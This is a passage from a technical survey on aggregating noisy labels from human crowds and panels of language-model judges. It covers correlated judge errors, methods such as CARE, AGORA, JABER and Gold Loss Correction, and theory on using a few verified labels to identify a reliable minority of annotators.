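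On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong, compared with the 0.02% expected if errors were independent. On the items that every model got wrong, half of the mistakes were labeling an item a contradiction when it was not, so the models shared a specific bias as well as a set of hard items.

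Kohli tested whether hard items alone could explain the overlap in errors by letting each model's error rate vary with how much people disagreed about an item. This explained 7% of the gap between actual and expected accuracy on MNLI, or 14% when the items were divided more finely. But disagreement among people is an incomplete measure of difficulty, because an item can be easy for people and hard for every model.

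Common ways of adding diversity also failed. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or sampling at a higher temperature left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. A panel with only the best model from each developer had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel of nine models.

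On the three datasets with human labels, Kohli estimated that panels of ten people had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. But the correct answers in this comparison are the majority opinions of the same population, so a mistake that most people share doesn't count as an error. The estimate therefore captures disagreement among people better than it captures their shared biases.

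Verified labels would have been more useful for choosing a model than for weighting the panel. The best model beat the majority vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points on three of the four datasets, while weights based on verified accuracies gained at most 0.2 points on any of them. Kohli used all 1,000 answers to identify the best model, so a project with 50 verified items would sometimes pick a different model and gain less. The nine models are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may make the same mistakes more or less often.

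### Separating quality from what judges share

If the shared part of the errors has a recognisable structure, a method can try to model it. Balasubramanian and colleagues' approach, described earlier, adds links between judges. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead adds confounders, which are hidden causes that affect many judges at once, such as a preference for long answers.

CARE starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, $\Theta$. Each entry shows how closely two judges are linked once the scores of all the others are taken into account. The method splits this matrix into two parts:

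$$\Theta=S-L$$

$S$ has few non-zero entries and contains the direct links between particular judges. $L$ has low rank, so a few hidden factors can explain it. One of those factors should be quality, and the others should be confounders.

For numerical scores, CARE-SVD gets the factors directly from $L$ and weights the judges by how strongly each is connected to the quality factor. For classes and preferences, CARE-Tensor uses $S$ to divide the judges into three groups that are roughly independent given the hidden factors. It then decomposes a three-way table of their scores, much as Zhang and colleagues did to initialize EM. With one confounder, it estimates four kinds of item: good or bad, each with the confounder present or absent. That would cover the four kinds of comment in the ten-annotator example, which Dawid-Skene could not represent.

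We still can't tell from the crowd labels which factor is quality. By default, CARE treats the factor that causes the strongest shared variation among the judges as quality. This is reasonable when confounders are weak or affect only a few judges, but it can fail when a biased group is large and consistent. In the ten-annotator example, the strongest pattern in the correlations between the annotators' answers gives each cue-follower about a third more weight than each careful annotator. The six cue-followers would then outvote the four careful annotators even if one of the six dissented.

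Where the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify the quality factor. Verified labels are optional in CARE, and identifying this factor is a much smaller task than estimating every judge's error rates.

The researchers tested the method on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small language models. On each of the six datasets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had an average error 3% to 25% lower than the best of the four existing methods. The next table gives accuracy in per cent on the other six.

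| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best of seven existing methods | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8 | 54.8 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize | 60.0 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

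CARE-Tensor beat majority vote on all six datasets and the best existing method on five. Dawid-Skene did 15 points worse than majority vote on both PKU datasets. This would be expected if EM converges on a bias the annotators share, although other violations of its model could also cause it. The two versions of CARE differ by up to 15 points, so choosing the wrong one can lose more points than the method gains.

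The hidden factors can also show what the judges have in common. On a set of peer reviews, scores for one confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. A project could use this finding to choose items for an expert to check, such as long reviews with high scores.

An outside test was less favourable to CARE. *AGORA* compared methods on 100 random panels of five language models, measuring how closely each method's combined scores ranked items in the same order as human ratings. CARE's rank correlations differed from those of a plain average by between −0.014 and +0.016. Five judges may be too few to separate several hidden factors.

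AGORA had a higher correlation than all seven established methods in the main comparison. On 50 news summaries, for example, its correlation was 0.545, against 0.518 for the plain average. But on sets of 50 translated segments, two simple weighting rules did slightly better. AGORA uses no verified labels. It runs EM on the ratings and gives more weight to judges whose ratings track the estimated quality. It assumes that judges err independently given an item's quality.

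To check that assumption, the paper looked at panels containing two models from the same family, and AGORA still beat the average in 96% of them. But Kohli's most correlated pairs came from different developers, so family membership is a poor test of shared errors. Beating the average also doesn't rule out a bias that affects both methods. The paper's impact statement says the aggregate "inherits biases that all judges share" because it comes from the judges alone, and recommends keeping human evaluation where the stakes are high.

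Tests of whether a language model can replace a human annotator have a similar problem. When no true labels exist, *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) approves a replacement if it does not noticeably lower agreement among annotators, so a model with the same bias as the people it replaces would pass.

### Deciding what to check next

CARE and AGORA combine answers that a project has already collected. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, consider a project that can still request more answers. When an item has a provisional label, the system can accept the label, ask another judge whether it is right, request a fresh label, send the item to a more reliable arbiter, or leave the item unresolved. Requests and wrong labels both have a cost.

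JABER keeps a probability for every combination of two unknowns: whether the label is right and whether a bias is influencing the judges. With one kind of bias, the chance that a judge supports the label is

$$\sigma(\pm w+u\,d),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The sign is plus if the label is right and minus if it is wrong. The number $w$ measures how well the judge can tell, $u$ is 1 if the bias is active and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the strength with which the bias favours the label.

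If $w=1$ and $d=2$, a judge supports a correct label 73% of the time without bias and a wrong label 73% of the time with bias. No number of such judgements can distinguish these two cases.

Suppose the system starts with 70% confidence in the label and a 30% probability that the bias is active. Seven of ten judges then support the label. A calculation that treats the judges as independent raises the confidence to 99%, while JABER's raises it to only 84%. If the label is in fact wrong and the bias is active, further judgements push the independent calculation towards 100%, while JABER's settles near 84%. At that point it is worth getting a different kind of evidence, such as a fresh label from a source less susceptible to the bias.

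The method requires the strengths $w$ and $d$ in advance. It also assumes that a bias stays the same while an item is being processed, and that judgements are independent given the bias and whether the label is correct. In their main test, Yang and colleagues used 16 claims with known labels to estimate the strengths and choose the experimental settings. The method therefore uses verified labels, even though the system is not given the answers for the items it processes.

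They then tested it on 40 factual claims, eight of which started with a wrong label. To create a shared bias, they gave the judges the same background account, which was sometimes misleading. In one case, the account gave the publication date of *The Hobbit* as 22 September 1937 instead of 21 September. Both the inspecting model and the relabelling model followed the account, and JABER's confidence in the resulting wrong label reached 76%. JABER still sent the claim to the arbiter, a model that looked for evidence without seeing the account and restored the right label.

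JABER ended with no wrong labels on the 40 claims and the version that assumed independence ended with one, a difference that could easily be chance. A simpler version that tracked correctness and bias separately also made no mistakes, though JABER's total cost was 2.7% lower. In simulations where the model of the judges was correct, JABER's average saving over that simpler version was 4.7%. But with smaller penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, JABER's average loss on the 40 claims was 19% higher than the simpler version's.

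The clearest evidence of shared mistakes comes from existing judgements on LLMBar, a test set with deliberately misleading answers. Later judgements supported the initial choice in 68.8% of cases when it was right and in 68.5% when it was wrong. Their agreement with the initial choice therefore gave almost no information about whether it was correct, and paying for more judgements increased the total cost.

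Modelling the bias also makes the system depend on how well the known items measure each source. In a test on health questions, a fresh label was estimated to be right 73% of the time, based on the known items. This was too low for JABER, which left every question unresolved. The fresh labels were actually right 80% of the time, and when they were cheap, accepting them cost less than using JABER.

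## Can verified labels rescue a minority that is right?

Sometimes most annotators are wrong. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) cites a survey in which more than 60% of people confidently said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, when it is Harrisburg. In such cases, the people who know the answer are a minority, and no analysis of the crowd labels alone can reliably identify them. A few verified labels are sometimes enough to do so, because they only have to show which group of annotators to believe.

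### Why crowd labels alone are not enough

Suppose 100 annotators rate 1,000 restaurants. Forty are honest, 40 want to mislead, and 20 answer at random. The misleading group first shuffles the list, so that each restaurant gets the ratings another one deserves, but otherwise imitates the honest group exactly, including its error rate.

The data now contain two groups of 40 whose members agree with each other equally often. If the shuffled ranking were the true one, the honest annotators and the impostors would swap roles, but the ratings would be the same. A rule that uses only the ratings therefore picks the same group in both cases and is wrong in one of them. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar use this argument in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) to show why the requester has to contribute some ratings when fewer than half of the annotators are reliable.

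If more than half of the annotators are honest, the rest are too few to form a group that looks equally convincing. As the honest share shrinks, there is room for more such groups. With 20% honest annotators, the data can contain five equally convincing groups, including the honest one, so a random guess picks the honest group one time in five.

In a two-class task, impostors only need to reverse every answer, because swapping the two class names fits the crowd labels equally well.

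### A few ratings by the requester

In the model of Steinhardt and colleagues, $n$ annotators rate $m$ items on a scale from 0 to 1. A share $\alpha$ of the annotators is reliable. In the simplest version, this means that their ratings match the requester's on average and their errors are independent. The others can do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable annotators behave. Each annotator rates about $k$ randomly assigned items, and the requester rates about $k_0$. The aim is to select a share $\beta$ of the items with an average quality at most $\epsilon$ below that of the $\beta m$ best items.

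If a fraction $\alpha$ of the $n$ annotators are reliable, they form one large cluster with at least $\alpha n$ members, because they rank the items in nearly the same order. At most $1/\alpha$ separate clusters of that size can exist, so there are no more than two if 40% of the annotators are reliable. The requester can rate a few items, compare each large cluster with those ratings, and keep the cluster that fits best.

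Finding the clusters is harder, because two annotators may have rated no items in common. The algorithm therefore estimates which items each annotator would put at the top. It fits these lists to the ratings while limiting how many different patterns they contain. To do this, it limits the nuclear norm of the table of lists, a computable substitute for its rank. It then scores each list against the requester's ratings, averages the $\alpha n$ best lists and turns the average into a final selection.

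This works with 99% probability if, up to constant factors,

$$k\ge\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4},\qquad k_0\ge\frac{\log\big(1/(\alpha\beta\epsilon)\big)}{\beta\epsilon^2}.$$

Neither number grows with the size of the dataset, provided that the number of annotators grows along with the number of items. The requester's ratings work like an opinion poll, whose precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. Doubling both the items and the annotators also doubles the ratings, so each item still gets the same number of ratings, and the reliable annotators still share a single ranking.

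The number of ratings required can be very large even though it does not grow. Suppose 40% of the annotators are reliable, the aim is to find the best half of the items, and the allowed loss is 0.1. With the constant factors set to 1, the formulas give about 780 ratings by the requester and 312,500 by each annotator. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the requester's number is close to the minimum, but they doubt that the annotators' number is. They hope for a bound that would be about 230 ratings per annotator in this example, but leave open whether any method achieves it.

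Reliable annotators may be harsher or more lenient than the requester as long as they rank the items in roughly the same order, but noise in their ratings weakens the guarantee. If items are simply good or bad and reliable annotators are right 60% of the time, the guaranteed maximum loss is three times as large as with perfect annotators. Offsetting that increase takes 81 times as many ratings from each annotator.

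In this scheme, the requester rates items after the crowd has finished, so colluding annotators cannot adapt to those ratings. This is an advantage over hidden test questions, which annotators may learn to recognise.

### A short list of candidates

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extends the idea beyond ratings. In its semi-verified model, a share $\alpha$ of a large dataset comes from the distribution of interest, and the rest can be anything. The learner also gets a small number of data points verified to come from that distribution.

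Learning with a few verified points is connected to list-decodable learning, in which an algorithm uses only the untrusted data and returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is approximately right. About $\log m$ verified points are enough to choose among $m$ candidates. Conversely, if $k$ verified points would be enough to solve the problem, one can build a list by repeatedly drawing $k$ untrusted points, treating them as verified and adding each solution. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is good, on average one draw in $(1/\alpha)^k$ contains only good points, which is about one in 16 when $\alpha$ is 40% and $k$ is 3.

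The list can be short because bad data can do harm in only a limited number of ways. Bad points that resemble the good ones barely change the answer, and those that differ strongly form their own clusters, which become separate candidates. Charikar and colleagues need a list of only about $1/\alpha$ candidates to estimate an average.

However, the best candidate on a short list may still be inaccurate. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, study this for the mean of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points in many dimensions. They prove that a longer list can contain a candidate within any chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the truth, measured in standard deviations. The list needs

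$$L=\exp\!\left(O\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\epsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

candidates, and about $\log L/\epsilon^2$ trusted points can choose among them. If a quarter of the data are good and the target is half a standard deviation, setting the constants to 1 gives about 2,200 candidates and only 31 trusted points. But the guarantee for their algorithm also requires more than $e^L$ untrusted points, which in this case is a number with over 900 digits. The theorem shows that few trusted points can be enough in principle, but nobody could collect the untrusted data it asks for.

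### How many verified labels does the choice take?

For class labels, a candidate is a complete labelling of the dataset, such as the combined answers of one group of annotators. Suppose one of two candidates is entirely right, and they differ on 20% of the items. A verified item can show which candidate is right only if they disagree on it. The chance that $s$ randomly chosen items include no such item is $0.8^s$, which falls below 1% at 21 items.

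Adding more candidates only slightly increases the number of verified items needed. Each number of verified items in the table guarantees a 99% chance of eliminating all the wrong candidates, provided each one differs from the right candidate on at least 20% of items.

| Candidates | Random verified items |
|---|---|
| 2 | 21 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 100 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 52 |

The items on which the candidates disagree are known before the expert starts work, so with two candidates, the expert can settle the choice by checking one of those items. Items on which all the candidates agree can't distinguish them, however many the expert verifies. Control questions with obvious answers catch careless annotators, but they are usually useless for choosing between candidates.

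Real candidates contain mistakes, so one check is seldom enough. If the better candidate is right on 90% of the contested items, a majority of five checks will favour it 99% of the time. If it is right on only 60%, the same confidence takes roughly 130 checks. In the ten-annotator example, the vote of the four careful annotators is right on about 90% of the items where it differs from the vote of the other six. Checking five contested comments would therefore usually identify the better group, whereas EM still produced the wrong answers with 50 verified comments clamped. However, someone has to separate the two groups first.

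In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) describe a way to train classifiers that uses an expert to label contested items. They assume that a share $\alpha$ of the annotators never makes a mistake. Suppose that share is 40%. If more than 60% of all annotators give the same answer, at least one perfect annotator must be among them, so the answer is right and the expert doesn't need to check it. Otherwise, at least 40% of the annotators are wrong on the item, whichever answer is correct. The expert labels it, and the procedure removes everyone who got it wrong. The perfect annotators then make up at least two thirds of those who remain, so majority vote works.

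The actual procedure uses a more cautious cut-off because it estimates agreement from a sample. Awasthi and colleagues prove that it needs at most $2/\alpha$ expert labels, and that one is enough when the share of perfect labelers is close to one half, such as 40%.

Few annotators are perfect, and the procedure would remove a good one after a single mistake. Zeng and Shen extend it to reliable annotators who sometimes err. Each expert label now removes some good annotators too, so the reliable share grows only if bad ones are removed at a higher rate. Their proof requires the reliable annotators' error rate to be below $\alpha/16$ on every item, which is 2.5% when 40% of annotators are reliable. The careful annotators in the ten-annotator example err 10% of the time, far above that limit. Lowering an annotator's weight after each mistake, instead of removing the annotator, might allow more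 errors, but this proof does not cover that rule.

### Reliable groups of one in a thousand

With an almost unlimited crowd, the reliable group can be tiny. In Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, every annotator labels $r$ random yes-or-no items, and reliable annotators mislabel each item independently with probability $p$. A fixed number of verified labels is enough to recover almost all the true labels if

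$$\alpha>\frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}.$$

The table shows the share of reliable annotators that the theorem requires.

| Labels per annotator | No errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 39% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.28% | 0.91% |

The threshold comes from a counting argument. Answers to $r$ items can form $2^r$ patterns, so the average share per pattern is $1/2^r$. Among the annotators who labelled a particular set of $r$ items, at least a share $\alpha(1-p)^r$ gives the correct pattern. Above the threshold, this share exceeds $1/2^r$, so we can rule out every pattern that is no more common than average and still keep the correct one. This always removes at least one wrong pattern, because the patterns can't all be more common than average. At the threshold, the unreliable annotators can make every pattern equally common, in which case the crowd labels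 contain no information.

With verified labels, an algorithm can use these exclusions to infer answers. Suppose each annotator labels two items, and for one pair the excluded pattern is "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. If the first answer is "yes", the second must be "yes" too. Every item has one answer that would determine the answers to at least half of the other items in this way. The algorithm provisionally gives each item the opposite answer and checks a random sample against verified labels. If the sample contains no mistakes, nearly all the provisional labels are probably right. If an item in the sample was labeled wrongly, its correct answer determines the answers to at least half of the others.

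The theorem requires about $n^r$ annotators for $n$ items when each annotator labels $r$ of them, because each possible set of $r$ items has to be labeled by many people. For 1,000 items, that means about a million annotators who label two items each, or $10^{30}$ who label ten. The number of verified labels does not depend on $n$, but for the fast algorithm it grows in proportion to $4^r$. With ten labels per annotator and 5% of the final labels allowed to be wrong, the fast algorithm needs more than 20 million verified labels. A slower method could work with about 700 if its constant factor were 1. Meister and Valiant leave open whether a much smaller crowd would be enough.

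In this model, the verified labels determine whose answers count as right, so "reliable" does not have to mean honest. The main example is a market survey in which full-time students are a small minority and nobody recorded which respondents were students. A few students' opinions on randomly chosen products would be enough to extract the preferences of all the students in the survey.

### Methods that use no verified labels

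Methods without verified labels have to assume a limit on the number of bad annotators. Awasthi and colleagues also consider a crowd with no perfect annotators, where good annotators err on at most a share $\epsilon$ of items and bad ones on at least $4\epsilon$. Two good annotators then disagree on at most $2\epsilon$ of items, while a good and a bad one disagree on at least $3\epsilon$. Linking annotators who disagree on at most $2\epsilon$ of items therefore separates the good from the bad. But bad annotators can also agree with each other, so the method has to assume that the good ones are a majority and choose the largest group.

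Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, estimate annotators' accuracies from how often pairs of them agree, discarding the most extreme values at each step. In theory, the method tolerates a share of adversaries of about $1/(2\log\log n)$ among $n$ annotators, which is still 16% when $n$ is ten billion. When they added adversaries to 17 real datasets, the method beat 12 others on 16 of them. On several large datasets, it coped with adversaries making up about half of the crowd, more than the theory guarantees. It was not always the best on the original data.

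In some tests, one trusted annotator was enough to overcome an adversarial majority. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, split annotators into two groups by their patterns of agreement, then accept either the larger group or the group containing an annotator known to be honest. On six real datasets with simulated adversaries, the two versions performed similarly when adversaries made up at most half of the crowd. The version with a trusted annotator also worked when adversaries were the majority. An expert who has labelled enough of the same items could presumably serve as the trusted annotator.

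In these tests, the adversaries all gave the same wrong answer on 50% or 90% of the items, which makes them easy to recognise. In simulations where they corrupted only a small share of the items and otherwise behaved like ordinary annotators, the method put everyone in one group and detected none of them. An unintended shared bias that affects a fifth of the items may be closer to this harder case.

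### When the right answer is not among the candidates

All the results for minorities require the reliable annotators to form a recognisable group. Real annotators may differ gradually, with some using a misleading cue often and others occasionally. Charikar and colleagues point out a related problem. If a false cluster lies very close to the real one, an algorithm has to merge them or risk splitting the real one in two. Merging mixes the bias into the best candidate, and splitting leaves fewer annotators to average out each other's mistakes.

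Annotators also have to label enough of the same items for their groups to be detectable. If each labels 50 of 1,000 items at random, two annotators share only 2.5 items on average. Distinguishing an 82% agreement rate from a 72% rate takes about 130 shared items for a single pair. Pooling many pairs helps, but it may not help enough for realistic crowds. Language models can label every item, so verified labels are easier to use as a selector with a panel of models than with a human crowd in which each person labels a small share of the items.

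If every annotator has the same bias, there is no correct minority to rescue. All the candidates contain the same mistakes, and an expert who checks only the items the candidates disagree on will never find these mistakes. Some of the verified items should therefore be chosen at random. If all the candidates share a mistake on 5% of the items, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those items. Finding one shows that even the best candidate is flawed, but not which other items are affected. If the mistakes follow a pattern, such as confusing one class with another, verified labels can help to correct them.

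## Can verified labels correct the noisy ones before a classifier is trained?

Suppose annotators hesitate to call comments abusive, so they label 60% of abusive comments harmless but only 5% of harmless comments abusive. They all share this habit, so no group of them is right where the others are wrong.

Majority vote makes this worse. If eleven such annotators label each comment and err independently, the majority label is "harmless" for 75% of abusive comments. With 101 annotators, this rises to 98%. Yet the votes separate the two classes, because about 40% of votes on an abusive comment are "abusive", against 5% on a harmless one. Someone who knew these two rates could set the cut-off at 22.5% instead of 50% and recover nearly all the correct labels, given enough votes per comment. Each rate determines one row of a confusion matrix, and a few verified comments are enough to estimate both.

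When each comment has only one label, there are no vote shares to compare. A classifier trained on the noisy labels can take their place, because it learns how often annotators call comments of a certain kind abusive. If a comment is truly abusive with probability $p$, annotators will label it abusive with probability

$$s=0.40\,p+0.05\,(1-p)=0.05+0.35\,p,$$

so $p=(s-0.05)/0.35$. This works whenever the two rows of the matrix differ, but the division magnifies errors in $s$, here by a factor of almost three. If annotators labelled 90% of abusive comments harmless, the factor would be 20, and at 95% the two rows would be equal and the labels would contain no information.

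### Gold Loss Correction

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, turned this idea into a training method called Gold Loss Correction. It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the noisy labels. Its output $f_j(x)$ is the probability that item $x$ has the noisy label $j$.
2. Run it on the verified items and average its outputs separately for each true class. If $A_i$ is the set of verified items of class $i$, the estimated confusion matrix is

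$$\hat C_{ij}=\frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{x\in A_i}f_j(x).$$

3. Train a new classifier $g$ to predict the true class. For noisy items, multiply its output by the matrix, giving $\hat C^{\mathsf T}g(x)$, and compare the result with the noisy label. For verified items, compare $g(x)$ with the true label directly.

The third step has the same effect as inverting the matrix, but doesn't require the inversion. If $g$ is certain that a comment is abusive, the matrix turns this into a prediction of 40% "abusive" labels and 60% "harmless" ones, which matches how the annotators label abusive comments. On a truly abusive comment, the average loss is 0.67 if $g$ answers "abusive" with certainty and 1.23 if it answers "harmless" with certainty. On a truly harmless comment, the average loss is 0.53 for "abusive" and 0.20 for "harmless". The right answer has the lower loss in both cases, even though most labels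 on abusive comments are wrong.

The accuracy of the matrix depends on how many verified items we use to estimate it. If we estimate the 60% by counting the annotators' labels on verified abusive comments, the standard error is 15.5 percentage points with ten comments and 4.9 points with a hundred. The corrected classifier should call a comment abusive when the true probability exceeds 50%. The table shows what happens to the classifier when the estimate is one standard error too high or too low. We assume that the 5% is known exactly.

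| Verified abusive comments | Estimate of the 60% | Actual cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% to 76% | 28% to 72% |
| 100 | 55% to 65% | 43% to 57% |

Even with ten comments, the classifier would usually get the clear cases right, and the error would matter only for ambiguous ones.

Gold Loss Correction can do better than these figures because it averages probabilities instead of counting labels. A good classifier gives every clearly abusive comment a probability close to 40%, so the average varies much less than a count of labels that are each either right or wrong. In one test by Hendrycks and colleagues, with 100 classes and about 25 verified images per class, replacing the estimated matrix with the true one reduced the average error by only 0.96 percentage points.

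The correction also works better when it averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its final answers. In the comment example, the first classifier always rates "harmless" as more likely, so counting its answers would produce two identical rows, and nothing could be corrected. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, counting answers gave an average error of 14.2%, while averaging probabilities gave 6.9%.

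### How much the correction gains

The researchers corrupted the labels of several datasets in three ways. Uniform noise replaces a label with a random class, flips always replace a given class with the same wrong class, and similar-class noise replaces a label with a related class, such as "couch" for "bed". They raised the noise strength from zero to 100% in steps of ten points. The table gives the error in per cent, averaged over all strengths, when 5% of the training items had verified labels. The column "matrix without verified labels" shows results for an earlier method that picks typical members of each class from the items the first classifier is most confident about.

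| Dataset and noise | Verified items | Verified items only | No correction | Matrix without verified labels | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 2,500 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, flips | 2,500 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 38.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes | 2,500 | 82.4 | 50.9 | 51.0 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-100, flips | 2,500 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 61.6 | 27.1 |
| Film reviews (IMDB), flips | 1,250 | 36.9 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 25.2 |
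| Film sentences (SST), flips | about 390 | 45.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 24.9 |

For uniform noise on CIFAR-10, verified labels barely improved on the earlier method. They help most with flips. When more than half of a class has the same wrong label, such as dogs labeled "cat", the items with the most confident "cat" labels may all be dogs. A few items verified as dogs can reveal this error, which can't be detected from the noisy labels alone.

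Very small verified sets gave uneven results. When labels were flipped on photographs of house numbers, verifying 0.1% of the images lowered the average error from 51.0% to 19.4%. With uniform noise, verifying 1% gave an error of 28.1%, worse than the 25.5% without correction.

These gains are also larger than should be expected in a typical project. The average includes noise levels at which nearly every label is wrong, and the noise was generated from a confusion matrix, so it matched the method's assumption by design. Clothing1M contains real labelling mistakes, since its million product photographs have labels taken from online shops. On that dataset, with 50,000 human-labelled images, the method reached an accuracy of 80.67%, compared with 79.03% when the matrix was estimated without verified labels.

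Younesian and colleagues estimated a separate matrix for each annotator in a crowd. Their simulations suggest that the correction is most useful when mistakes follow a pattern. They simulated six annotators who were wrong 60% of the time on average. When the annotators confused particular classes, the method with verified labels had an error rate of 8.3%, compared with 18.8% for the method without them. When mistakes were spread evenly over the classes, the error rates were 28.3% and 29.6%.

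### Mistakes that depend on the item

Gold Loss Correction can fix the hesitant annotators' bias, which depends only on the true class. It cannot fix the bias of the six cue-followers from the ten-annotator example, because that bias depends on whether a comment contains a swear word.

Suppose we have only the cue-followers' labels. A classifier trained on them learns that comments with a swear word have a 95% chance of being labelled abusive, and comments without one have a 5% chance. Of the verified abusive comments, 80% contain a swear word, so their average prediction is 77%, which is the cue-followers' true accuracy. The average for harmless comments is 23%. But the matrix built from these averages is symmetrical, so the best cut-off is still 50%, and the corrected classifier gives the same answer as the original on every comment.

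Verifying more comments to improve the estimate would not help, because the estimate is already right. A separate matrix for comments without swear words would not help either. The cue-followers label 5% of these comments as abusive, whether or not they are, so the matrix's two rows would be identical. Information about which of these comments are abusive has to come from other annotators or from the verified labels themselves.

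The classifier's predictions can reveal a problem with the matrix. If mistakes depended only on the class, no comment could have more than a 77% chance of being labelled abusive, because that is the rate for comments that are certainly abusive. A prediction of 95% therefore contradicts the matrix. Neural networks are often overconfident, as Hendrycks and colleagues found with theirs, so one should first check the predictions against noisy labels that the classifier has not seen. This check needs no verified labels beyond those used for the matrix.

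Most real noise probably lies between these two cases. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) produces label noise by degrading images, and in every setting the error rates varied between images of the same class. Its labels were also closer to real human disagreement than labels from an older method of simulating item-dependent noise. On medical images, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods that estimate a single matrix did much worse when the noise depended on the item. Those methods used no verified labels, but verified labels would only have improved the estimate of a matrix that doesn't describe the noise.

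A class-level correction can still be a useful approximation. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) defends the class-level assumption by noting that it has worked in practice even where noise may vary between items. Hendrycks and colleagues found support for this in one experiment, which used noisy CIFAR-10 labels from a weak classifier whose mistakes depend on the image. With 2,500 verified images, the correction lowered the error from 27.1% to 21.9%. Adding the verified images to the earlier method's training data, without improving its matrix, could achieve about 1.6 points of that reduction.

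The alternative is to estimate a separate transition matrix for every item and annotator, which requires far more information than a crowd provides. *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) counts at least $r\times n\times K^2$ unknowns for $n$ items with $r$ labels each and $K$ classes. LabelMe, with about 2,500 crowd labels and eight classes, would have 160,000. The paper instead trains one network to model the whole crowd's mistakes and adapts only the last layer to each annotator. This method assumes that similar annotators are confused by similar items, so it can model errors caused by a shared cue, but it still needs some reliable labels to identify them as errors.

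### Combining the classifier with the annotators

Gold Loss Correction adjusts the loss and leaves the noisy labels unchanged. Another approach is to replace the labels with better ones. *Trustable Co-label Learning from Multiple Noisy Annotators* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) does this by combining the annotators' answers for each item with the prediction of a classifier trained on similar items.

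The method starts with majority vote as the pseudo-labels. In each round, it estimates the annotators' confusion matrices from the current pseudo-labels and combines their answers as in the E-step of Dawid-Skene. It also trains a classifier on the pseudo-labels. If $a_i(k)$ is the probability of class $k$ according to the annotators and $d_i(k)$ is the probability according to the classifier, the new pseudo-label is

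$$q_i(k)\propto\frac{a_i(k)\,d_i(k)}{\rho_k},$$

where the class share $\rho_k$ comes from the verified items. Dividing by it prevents the class share from counting twice. After the last round, the method trains a fresh classifier on the final pseudo-labels and the verified labels together.

The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose the annotators give a comment a 40% chance of being abusive, the classifier gives it 99%, and both classes are equally common. The combined probability is 98.5%, so the classifier's prediction outweighs the annotators' labels. But if the classifier is right only 70% of the time when it is that confident, its prediction should count as 70%, and the combined probability is 61%. The method uses the verified items to calibrate the classifier in this way. In the first round of one experiment, calibration cut the average gap between confidence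 and accuracy from 9.9 to 3.7 percentage points. It also raised the classifier's accuracy from 30% to 43%, because adjusting each class's probabilities can change which class has the highest one.

Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 verified images. Each of the other 49,000 images had labels from three of 30 simulated annotators, who erred independently. In the third and hardest set, two thirds of the annotators were wrong 70% or 80% of the time, and the rest recognised only three of the ten classes and guessed on the others. LabelMe and CUBShape have real crowd labels, which in CUBShape describe the shapes of birds. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

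| Dataset | Verified items | Majority vote | Best earlier method | Best earlier method after fine-tuning | Trustable Co-label Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, set 1 | 1,000 | 71.77 | 91.42 | 91.56 | 92.50 |
| CIFAR-10, set 2 | 1,000 | 52.19 | 89.77 | 90.66 | 92.86 |
| CIFAR-10, set 3 | 1,000 | 44.72 | 83.47 | 83.58 | 86.78 |
| CIFAR-10, set 4 | 1,000 | 68.94 | 88.81 | 88.90 | 91.16 |
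| LabelMe | 80 | 79.35 | 86.04 | 86.89 | 88.09 |
| CUBShape | 100 | 91.42 | 92.18 | 92.28 | 92.64 |

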